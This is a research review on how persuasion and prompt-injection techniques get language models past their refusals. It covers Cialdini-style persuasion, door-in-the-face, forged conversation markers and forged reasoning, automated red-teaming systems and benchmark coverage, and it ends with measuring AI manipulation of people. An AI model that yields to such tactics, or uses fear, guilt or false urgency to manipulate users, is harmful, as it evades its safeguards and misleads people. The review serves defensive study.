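A model that refuses a plain request may answer a persuasive rewrite because the rewrite is also longer, more polite and often vaguer, rather than because of the persuasion. Meincke and colleagues controlled for this in 2025 by pairing each persuasive prompt with one of similar length, tone and context that left out or neutralised the persuasion principle. They tested two requests and seven principles on GPT-4o mini, with 1,000 conversations for each version of each prompt, or 28,000 in total. Average compliance was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. In 2026 they applied the same design to six regulated substances and three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5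 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) in 126,000 conversations, and average compliance was 35.3% with the controls and 51.3% with the persuasive prompts.

The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model complied, first without the principle and then with it.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances, newer models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
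| Commitment | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |
| All seven | 28 → 67 | 39 → 77 | 35 → 51 |

Commitment did best overall in both studies. The researchers tested it with the foot-in-the-door method, first getting the model to do something milder, such as using a gentler insult. The ranking of the other principles was much less stable. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect shrank from 39 to 28 percentage points, and only commitment kept its rank. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model, the principles helped in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the model already complied almost always or almost never, so no effect could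 show.

The newer study avoided that problem by choosing substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. This makes the effect easier to detect, but the 16-point average is weak evidence about requests that models refuse every time. For the substances tested, the result is solid. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. All three models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes noted there that the user was flattering them. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant but not immune.

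The lidocaine control prompts all asked the same model for the same thing, but compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the sentences around the question. In the 2026 study, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion. Incidental wording can evidently affect compliance more than the principle being tested, so Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

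### Different models, different weak points

Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 attack prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums in the first five months of 2025, altered each in 71 ways, and tried the results on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for Base64, a standard way of encoding text. They conclude that psychological manipulation is now the dominant threat.

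That conclusion is too strong. The 4.9% is the success rate of the best psychological alteration, not the average for all of them. Padding a prompt with harmless text, which applies no social pressure, succeeded in 4.4% of attempts, compared with 3.4% for claiming expertise. The paper's breakdown by risk score also gives success rates of 11% and 17%, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. Its finding that few alterations transfer between model families is more useful here. Only 16.9% of them succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family. The Claude 4 models were weakest against emotional appeals and role-play, which OpenAI's models resisted better.

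*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) reports that the effectiveness ranking of Cialdini's principles also differs from model to model. An uncensored model rewrote 520 harmful requests once for each principle, and the researchers sent the rewrites to six open models. Authority was the most effective principle on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3. Scarcity was the most effective on Llama 2, and unity on DeepSeek. Reciprocity was the least effective on five of the six models.

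The study's overall gains look larger than they are because a request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, whereas the plain request was tried only once. Llama 3 answered 20% of the plain requests and 46% of the rewritten ones, but seven independent tries at 20% would succeed at least once 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79% of the time. That figure may be too high, since a model that refuses a plain request once may refuse it every time, but a fair comparison would have used seven neutral rewrites. The evidence for persuasion is stronger on Phi-4, where seven tries at the plain rate of 0.8% would succeed only about 5% of the time and the rewrites reached 29%. Even so, Phi-4's replies contained little harmful information, with the average score rising from 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

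*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of persuasion strategies by their effect was very similar across five open models, rather than specific to each model. The researchers gave the models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as arguing that remote work raises productivity and arguing that it lowers it. Without any cue, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, for instance one that mentioned an emergency or the user's rank, and counted how often the model followed that instruction alone. They tested 400 phrases, about thirty for each of 13 strategies, and found that the phrases shifted the models' choices.

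The two results may both be right. Geng and colleagues deliberately avoided requests that a model might refuse, so differences in safety training could hardly affect their ranking. Models may respond to social cues in broadly similar ways except when they get requests they were trained to refuse, because developers do that training differently. Using thirty phrasings per strategy also averages out much of the effect of incidental wording, which a single rewrite per request does not.

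In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested a version of Zeng and colleagues' method on recent Anthropic models. Franco used one persuasive rewrite of each of 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The rewrites succeeded on 3.00% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with its successor, Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5 also left many prompts unanswered, but its rate was still low among prompts that drew a reply, at 0.7% compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The attacking model changed between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tests, so Franco trusts the direction of the difference but not its exact size.

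The 0.42% is the rate for a single prompt and the 92% from 2024 is the rate for as many as 400, so comparing them does not show that the problem has nearly gone. If attempts were independent, 0.42% per prompt would grow to about 81% over 400 prompts, although the results on GPT-4 suggest that the actual success rate would level off well below that. Persistence within one conversation can also work. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that after five turns of ordinary persuasion by another model, some leading models wrote essays they normally refuse to write. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes newer models as harder to sway than their predecessors. This is true of the two Meincke studies, but a new release can also be easier to sway, as Fable 5.1 was.

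### Asking for too much first

Door-in-the-face, a large request followed by a smaller one, allows a closer comparison with people because psychologists have studied it for fifty years. In the original field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the small request after refusing the large one, compared with 16.7% of those asked only the small one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller effect. One found an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a compliance rate of 29% to about 38%. In people, the technique works only if the same person makes both requests without delay. Zeng and colleagues' catalogue includes it, but they tested it as a single message, so the model never refused the large request, which is the step that is supposed to produce the effect.

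*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) restored the refusal step. The 60 small requests each asked for one negative opinion about a type of real institution. The large version asked for a complete ranking, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Nine models received the small requests both on their own and after refusing the large version.

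Door-in-the-face, which follows a refused large request with a small one, had opposite effects on different models. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the small requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the large one, a bigger gain than in the original human experiment. Three other Anthropic models gained between 14 and 26 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 each fell about 16 points, and the remaining two models showed no clear change. A red team that tested only one model could therefore be wrong about how the technique affects others.

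To find out why, Jordan also had each model refuse an unrelated large request before it received the small one. All nine models complied more after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one, by between 1 and 23 points. Retreating from a large request to a smaller related one therefore raises compliance on all nine models, as it does with people. The models differ in how an earlier refusal affects the next answer. Refusing an unrelated request raised compliance by 17 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by about 30 points on Haiku 4.5.

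The choice of baseline also mattered. Opening with a harmless factual question lowered compliance with the small request on every model, by 18 points on average. If Jordan had used those conversations as the baseline, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

The gains also depended on what the small request was for. On requests from public safety tests, most of which ask for something usable such as instructions or code, no model gained significantly and Opus 5 lost 13 points. Jordan then had 265 of these requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time. Jordan finds no similar effect in people in the research on door-in-the-face, although a person might well discuss a crime while declining to help with it. The main result comes from one kind of question, in English, which Jordan selected because Opus 5 sometimes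 refused it, so it is evidence about this technique and not about persuasion generally.

### Why social cues move models

If models inherit social responses from human text, a cue should work even on harmless questions and when the message's content stays the same. Two sets of experiments on factual or either-or questions suggest that it does. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) separated the content of advice from the label on its source, and found that models gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from human experts than from other language models. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels can pull models towards an answer whether or not it is correct. Neither result can be a failure of safety training, since the models had nothing dangerous to withhold.

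Some prompts in the 2026 Meincke study hint at how such a response might arise. They cast the model as a student and varied who approached the student, for example a relative or a stranger. A model that complies more often with the relative may simply be continuing the story as a human author would.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasion on open models in several Indian languages and found the models more vulnerable in English and Hindi, which they handle well, than in languages they handle badly. Authority, misrepresentation and logical appeal were the strongest techniques, much as in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment. The language pattern is only weak evidence that models' social responses come from human text. A model plausibly has to understand an appeal to respond to it, but a model with a poor grasp of a language also struggles to write a harmful answer in it.

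The rival explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and that persuasion works by making refusal look unhelpful. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that explicitly telling models to support or challenge a claim had a much larger effect than mentioning what the user believed. A person who wanted to please would probably pay more attention to the user's opinion, so this looks more like following instructions than trying to please the user.

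Exposure to human text also cannot by itself explain the differences between models. All of these systems learned from huge amounts of human writing, yet within the same three trials, persuasion worked on 88% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude 1. Door-in-the-face increases compliance in some model families and reduces it in others. Later training, in which developers teach a model what to refuse and how to treat users, probably accounts for much of the difference. Running the same prompts on a model before and after that stage would test this directly, but Zeng, Meincke, Geng and Jordan all tested finished models.

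The social content may hardly matter, however, and any change of wording might have the same effect. The spread among Meincke and colleagues' controls and the success of plain padding in PrompTrend both support this. Zeng and colleagues' results with one defence, which splits the text into different tokens while keeping its meaning, also support it. The defence cut the success rate on Llama-2 from 92% to 24%, although a human reader would have found the argument just as persuasive. But the altered text may just have been harder for Llama-2 to follow, since the same defence reduced the rate on GPT-4 only to 76%.

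Rewording alone cannot explain the effects. Geng and colleagues compared social phrases with nonsense phrases and with no added phrase, and the social phrases had effects that neither length nor position could explain. In Meincke and colleagues' authority test, the two prompts differed only in who had supposedly made the promise. The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Models learn from human text what usually follows a social cue. Later training strengthens, weakens or reverses that response, and accidental differences in wording add variation that can be larger than either effect. A catalogue can therefore include techniques from psychology as candidates to try, but its success rates have to come from tests on the particular model.

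### Techniques with no counterpart

Some attacks on models have no human version because of how a model receives its input. The developer's rules, the user's message and the model's own earlier replies all arrive as one stretch of text, with markers to show which is which. In structural spoofing, one of the PIAtlas classes, an attacker forges those markers, for instance to invent a conversation in which the model has already agreed. The nearest human equivalent is a forged letterhead, which can impersonate someone else but can't make an employee remember having agreed. Interviewees in *Summon a demon and bind it* also described blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions, which the paper notes one would not give to a human.

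People have some weaknesses that models lack. An employee at the end of a long shift may approve a request they would have questioned in the morning, and may obey a caller for fear of losing their job. A model does not tire over the day. Models do become less reliable in long conversations, but each new conversation starts from the same state. A model also has no job to lose, which may be why threats were among the weaker techniques in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment.

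Other techniques work on both people and models, but for different reasons. A deadline sways people partly because it leaves them less time to check. In the 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues, telling GPT-4o mini that it had only 60 seconds to help raised compliance with the request for an insult from 13% to 85%, although the model had no less time to respond. The remedy therefore also differs, because an employee can regain time to think by hanging up and calling back, while a model that pauses can only reread the same misleading text.

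## How a catalogue guides automated attacks on models

A technique that works on one model may fail on another, so a red team has to try each entry in a catalogue on each model. This is slow by hand, and several research groups have built programs that write attacks, try them and learn from the failures. Most of these programs aim for the highest possible attack success rate, which they can reach by finding one technique that works and using it everywhere. That rate shows that the model is weak, but not in how many ways, and a developer who fixes the one weakness may think no others remain. Technique coverage, the share of a catalogue's entries for which at least one attack succeeded, helps show the range of weaknesses.

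A search method with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of two search methods within ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. One method kept refining attacks that already worked, and the other kept looking for new ones. The first succeeded more often, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the second found 81.

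### Why untested classes matter

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a model is only as robust as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis put this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the model's survival rate for class c, meaning the share of scenarios in which it withstands the best attacker who uses only that class. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a red team tested, then:

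min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Every tested class is also in the full set, so the lowest survival rate among the tested classes can't be below the lowest rate overall. The two are equal only if the red team tested a class with the lowest overall rate. The survival rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| PIAtlas class | Invented survival rate | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 90% | Yes |
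| Structural spoofing | 70% | Yes |
| Obfuscation | 85% | No |
| Social engineering | 80% | Yes |
| Scenario framing | 40% | No |
| Output coercion | 75% | No |

The red team would report a worst case of 70%, but the true worst case is 40%. Even 40% overstates how often the model would survive an attacker who can switch between classes, because that attacker breaks a scenario if any class works on it. If the classes worked independently, the model would survive in 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 13% of scenarios. In practice, a scenario that is easy for one class is often easy for another, so the real figure would probably lie between 13% and 40%.

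According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 includes a test of an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, against an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack after seeing how the target responds. The model withstood the attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and a free choice of technique, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use forged turns of conversation. The best possible attacker would never do better with fewer options, but real tests always use a weaker one. The unrestricted attacker in this test had evidently not made full use of forged turns.

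### What common benchmarks leave out

Researchers can use PIAtlas to check which classes a benchmark contains. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class as present if at least 5% of a benchmark's attack templates used it. Of four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for AI agents, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent contain two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn contain four. None of these benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing. A defence that scores well on one of them may therefore have no protection against a class that the benchmark doesn't test.

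They then compared the benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attacks when its defences stopped them. Competitors used social engineering in 67% of 4,000 sampled templates, compared with 29% of the templates from thirteen benchmarks. The gaps for structural spoofing and obfuscation were larger.

The benchmark average may be misleading because 2,000 of the 4,663 templates are repetitive ones from Agent Security Bench. The third column below shows the shares without that benchmark.

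| Class | All thirteen benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Most of the gap in social engineering disappears without that one benchmark, and correcting for extra labels lowers the competition's figure to about 59%. These adjustments affect the gaps in structural spoofing and obfuscation much less. Those gaps also make sense, because the competition's defences included classifiers that inspected the text, which gave competitors good reason to disguise it. Benchmarks, however, used scenario framing more than competitors did.

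These submissions show that people who face a live defence choose a different mix of techniques from people who write benchmarks, so a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it would resist live attackers. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the share of its attacks that belongs to each class. The submissions don't show which classes work best, since most failed and all targeted one kind of assistant.

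### How AutoPI works

AutoPI is a program that uses PIAtlas as a search plan to test for indirect prompt injection. Each scenario pairs a user's harmless task with an attacker's goal, such as getting the assistant to send a phishing link. AutoPI's full search has three phases.

1. It tries one fixed template, usually one that comes with the benchmark.
2. It sweeps the catalogue. A language model reads the definition of each sub-technique and writes one short attack that uses it. There are 132 of these, because AutoPI adds an entry for a PIAtlas technique that had no sub-techniques.
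3. It reworks the failures. A judge model reads what the target did and diagnoses why the attack failed, for instance because the target treated the text as mere data. The first model then writes up to three new versions that keep the same sub-technique.

The program makes at most 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario. It stops at the first success, so it never tries the later entries on a scenario where an early attempt succeeds.

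To measure coverage, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack three times. The labeller saw only the text, not which program had written it or which technique was intended. A technique counted if at least two of the three labellings included it. They used the same procedure for every attacker in the study.

The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that also served as AutoPI's writer and judge. The second was Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial Anthropic model and the more robust of the two. AgentDojo supplied 949 scenarios in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Cost limited the Haiku 5.5 tests to a sample of 97.

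AutoPI was compared with three recent adaptive attackers and with the fixed template alone. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and the library used here came from practice attacks on Qwen3.6-35B itself. Climbing the Hill was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful attacks on a series of increasingly robust models. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve each attack step by step and needs no advance training.

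An attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave every attacker roughly the same amount of computing, rather than the same number of attempts, in their main comparison of success rates on Qwen. PIMiner got 32 attempts per scenario and Climbing the Hill got 41, but AutoDojo used about three times its share of computing. The coverage figures and all the Haiku results come from longer runs, in which the rivals had as many attempts as time allowed.

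### What the sweep found

The table shows the results on AgentDojo. The last row covers a second version of AutoPI, which skips the sweep and uses up to 601 attempts to rework the fixed template.

| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded on Qwen (of 34) | Qwen scenarios broken | Classes that succeeded on Haiku (of 6) | Haiku scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 5 | 10.4% | 3 | 4 of 97 |
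| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 2 | 5 of 97 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 4 | 5 of 97 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2%, without the hardest group | 1 | 4 of 57 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 42.9% | 5 | 6 of 97 |
| AutoPI, template only | 20 | 68.2% | 3 | 6 of 97 |

On Qwen, the full sweep succeeded at least once with 31 of the 34 techniques (91%), while no rival exceeded 65%. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios, but its attacks were similar to one another. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the model was obliged to comply. Training Qwen on those attacks might mostly teach it to distrust claims of authority.

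AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue that measures its coverage, so the comparison may be circular. Damianakis and Psounis first compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. The full sweep still led, but only by 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. They then used software to measure how much the successful texts differed from each other, without reference to the catalogue. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's by one measure and more varied by another. AutoPI led on both measures only when they left out the scenarios that the fixed template had already broken. The sweep does produce more variety, but the gap between 31 and 22 probably exaggerates how much.

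The sweep also broke few additional scenarios. Reworking the template broke 68.2% of the Qwen scenarios, and the two versions of AutoPI together broke 70.6%. A red team that already has a good template and only wants to know where a model can fail would gain about two percentage points from the catalogue. The catalogue is more useful to a team without a good template. On IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from a public competition, the AgentDojo template broke none. With the same number of attempts, reworking it broke 12 and the full sweep broke 14.

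There were too few successful attacks on Haiku 5.5 to rank the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the rivals', but the difference is one or two scenarios. They also report 25% to 400% higher coverage, based on five classes against four, two and one. The more informative result is that none of the four adaptive attackers broke more than about a tenth of the Haiku scenarios it tried, although the fixed template alone broke four.

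A model may still be vulnerable to a technique that never succeeded against it. In the full sweep on Qwen, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in no successful attack. But emotional appeal, rewording and splitting the text into fragments all failed for AutoPI and worked for one of its rivals. AutoPI also starts with the techniques its makers think most promising, so some of the others may have been tried only a few times.

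### A generous test with gaps

AutoPI's attacker has advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. It knows what the user asked for, sees what the assistant did after each attempt, and can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. Damianakis and Psounis call this threat model "deliberately permissive" and say the results do not estimate real-world risk. They chose it because a model that resists the standard templates may still have weaknesses that only a persistent, well-informed attacker would reveal.

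In other respects the test is too easy on the models. AutoPI uses one sub-technique per attack, whereas real attacks usually combine several. Trying every pair would take 8,646 attacks per scenario, before any revision. AutoPI also does not choose where the text appears, hide it in images or search for meaningless strings that happen to work. A stronger attack-writing model might also do better. On IPI Arena, the one used failed to produce a usable attack in 24% of the full sweep's attempts, because it declined some of the goals.

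Defences around the model can block most replayed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful attacks on Qwen with each of three protective systems in place, and only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again. An attacker who adapted to those systems would presumably do better. The systems also reduced the assistant's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

### Training on narrow attacks

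In adversarial training, developers show a model texts that have fooled it or similar models, and train it to carry on with the user's task instead. If the attacks are all alike, the model may learn to recognise only that one pattern.

In a pilot study for *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on standard attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker that earns a reward for each success. The RL-Hammer attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the model was more vulnerable to one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

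That increase, the most quoted result, is not typical of the pilot. The average success rate of the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive attacker's rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The narrow training data gave the model partial protection and, for one family, none. The training method also mattered a great deal. When He and colleagues trained the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's task, the average for unseen fixed attacks dropped to 4.2% and the adaptive attacker's rate to 27.5%.

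In a later study, *PIPETTE*, the same team (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, as sources of training data. They ran the programs against two small models, trained each model on the attacks that worked, and then tested it with three attacks not used in training. PISmith was the stronger attacker, succeeding on 69% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. But training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of four comparisons.

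| Model and training method | Worst-case success rate after RL-Hammer data | After PISmith data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying good answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |

Each rate comes from 40 scenarios, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points is one scenario. Only the first row shows a gap of more than two scenarios. The study is good evidence that lessons from a more successful attacker aren't automatically better, but weak evidence that they are worse.

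He and colleagues blame a lack of variety, and their attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for a success that uses a new strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and software reduces the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, which the team calls a dictionary. The extra reward is larger when the current dictionary explains less of the successful attack. The program rebuilds the dictionary as it goes, so an attacker can't keep earning the reward by repeating one new trick.

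Adaptive attackers succeeded against models trained with the full PIPETTE process in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo scenarios. But the process also includes a new way of training the defender, so that result does not show how much the variety of attacks contributed. The AutoPI work does not measure this either, because Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on its attacks. The direct test would be to train copies of one model on equal numbers of attacks, with one set varied and the other repetitive, and compare how well they resist kinds of attack that were in neither set.

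### What the AI companies do

Large developers already treat variety as a goal. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had built an automated system to attack Gemini continually, because looking for weaknesses by hand is slow. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its newer red-teaming system is rewarded for fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not for new wordings. Google DeepMind has not published the list of techniques or coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare its results with anyone else's.

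OpenAI has trained an attacking model called GPT-Red. In each round, GPT-Red tries attacks on a defending model, revises them and submits its best one. Both models then learn from the outcome. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that a strong attacker "should not collapse to a single style of attack", even when its goal stays the same. They train GPT-Red against many defenders at once so that it does not just learn the quirks of one. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red did settle on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

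OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's help, is its most robust model against prompt injection so far. But GPT-Red used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind, so the improvement may come more from the amount of training than from its variety.

### Whether a catalogue helps detection

A defender can also give a catalogue to a model that monitors for attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with jailbreaks. The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English text, in two-hour sessions. Of the students' 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. The researchers then sorted the techniques into seven families, based partly on earlier studies and partly on the students' attempts. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation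 to 17.2% for data poisoning, which here means giving the model false premises or bad examples during the conversation. Plain requests that used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time.

In the detection test, GPT-5 was given the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It caught 65.9% without the catalogue and 78.0% with it in the instructions. The results differed on 15 conversations, and the catalogue helped in 13. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

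However, all 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. Because the test included no innocent conversations, it can't show whether the catalogue made GPT-5 better at telling jailbreaks from innocent conversations or just more likely to flag any conversation. A second task gives some reason to suspect the latter. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques in a conversation, it found on average only 22% of the correct families without the catalogue and 26% with it. That figure should have risen more if the catalogue had helped mainly by making GPT-5 better at recognising techniques.

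The list also had an advantage because Giarrusso and colleagues had refined it using attacks from the same event. A company that wanted to use a catalogue this way would need to test it on new attacks and on ordinary conversations, including those of novelists and security researchers, whose requests can look like jailbreaks.

### What the list omits

A red team that works through a catalogue may stop looking for attacks outside it. The inequality for tested classes also applies to the catalogue as a whole. If the catalogue omits a model's weakest point, testing every entry will still overstate the model's robustness. A coverage figure of 100% may then make the red team more confident than it should be.

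PIAtlas does not cover how an attack reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case that Anthropic described in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to notice attacks in tool output made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in. A tester who tried every technique in PIAtlas, but only through tool output, would have missed this weakness because it depended on where the instructions appeared rather than on their wording.

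Attackers without a catalogue also have blind spots. PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo did not have to follow PIAtlas, and each succeeded with 21 or 22 of the techniques PIAtlas lists. Together they succeeded with 28. These counts may understate their range, because they leave out any techniques the three found that PIAtlas does not list. Still, a program rewarded only for success is likely to keep using a technique that works, whereas a sweep tries every entry until something succeeds.

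Red teams can also extend a list when they find something new. Google says it catalogues new kinds of attack from its own testers and from outside programmes. OpenAI issued a security update for Atlas, its web browser, after its automated red-teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injections. The organisers of the competition behind IPI Arena drew up their list by reading participants' attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the 27 strategies they found, of which each attempt used about four on average.

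Some newly discovered attacks fit an existing catalogue entry. GPT-Red found an attack in which a search result imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. PIAtlas already lists forged reasoning under fabricated dialogue. A red team that had tested only one example of fabricated dialogue could still have missed this attack.

Instead of using a fixed list, PIPETTE adds to its dictionary whenever an attack succeeds in a way the program can't yet explain. But each run produces its own dictionary, so two teams can't use them to compare results, and a strategy is added only after the attacker happens to find it. A fixed catalogue and an open-ended search therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, and a red team can run both within its computing budget. AutoPI's sweep without any reworking succeeded with 26 techniques on Qwen, more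 than any rival, using about 30% of the full version's computing. The rest of the budget could go to a search that ignores the list and to retrying successful attacks through other channels.

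## Measuring how AI systems manipulate people

Language models can also manipulate people. A transcript alone doesn't show whether the manipulation worked, so researchers measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, which are signs of a manipulation technique that a reader can count in a transcript. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model.

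Researchers can measure a model's propensity to manipulate by counting how often it uses the techniques in a catalogue. These counts do not appear to be a good guide to harm, because a large experiment at Google DeepMind found no consistent link between using more of the techniques and changing more minds.

### From a map of mechanisms to eight cues

The experiment builds on the 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which describes six mechanisms, or psychological processes, through which generative AI can persuade people, and lists 37 model features that can trigger them. El-Sayed and colleagues drew on research in fields from psychology to robotics, held workshops with academics, and kept only mechanisms that earlier work clearly linked to persuasion. They then ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to damage a person's reasoning, regardless of what the person ends up doing.

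| Mechanism | Examples of model features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings, a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user's emotions | Intermediate |
| Altering the choice environment | Anchoring on a first figure, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
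| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because an honest adviser also chooses reasons that matter to the listener, such as a train's speed for someone in a hurry. But it can strengthen the other mechanisms, for instance by directing frightening messages at people prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is not an exact science.

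El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of manipulation because its outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice about a child's meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The researchers still expect manipulation to lead to harmful outcomes more often, since people whose reasoning has been impaired are more likely to choose badly. If so, counting manipulative techniques would also help predict harmful outcomes.

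Akbulut and colleagues based eight cues on part of the map. They consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and chose the cues that seemed most important for tracking threats to a person's ability to deliberate.

- **Appeal to fear:** exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
- **Appeal to guilt:** making someone feel that they have acted badly, or are doing so by not acting.
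- **Othering and maligning:** attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or blaming someone unfairly.
- **Doubt in the environment:** undermining trust in the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media.
- **Doubt in perception:** undermining the user's confidence in their own memory, abilities or point of view.
- **False promises:** offering a reward that the speaker cannot guarantee and that is very unlikely to arrive.
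- **Social conformity pressure:** pressing the user to follow the norms of another person, a group or society.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** pressing for a decision by stressing a time limit or short supply.

Most of these come from the "manipulative strategies" row of the map. The list omits flattery and the selective use of facts. It also omits false expertise, even though deception is in the highest risk group. A chatbot that falsely claimed to be a doctor and calmly recommended a supplement could therefore score zero.

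### Nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro

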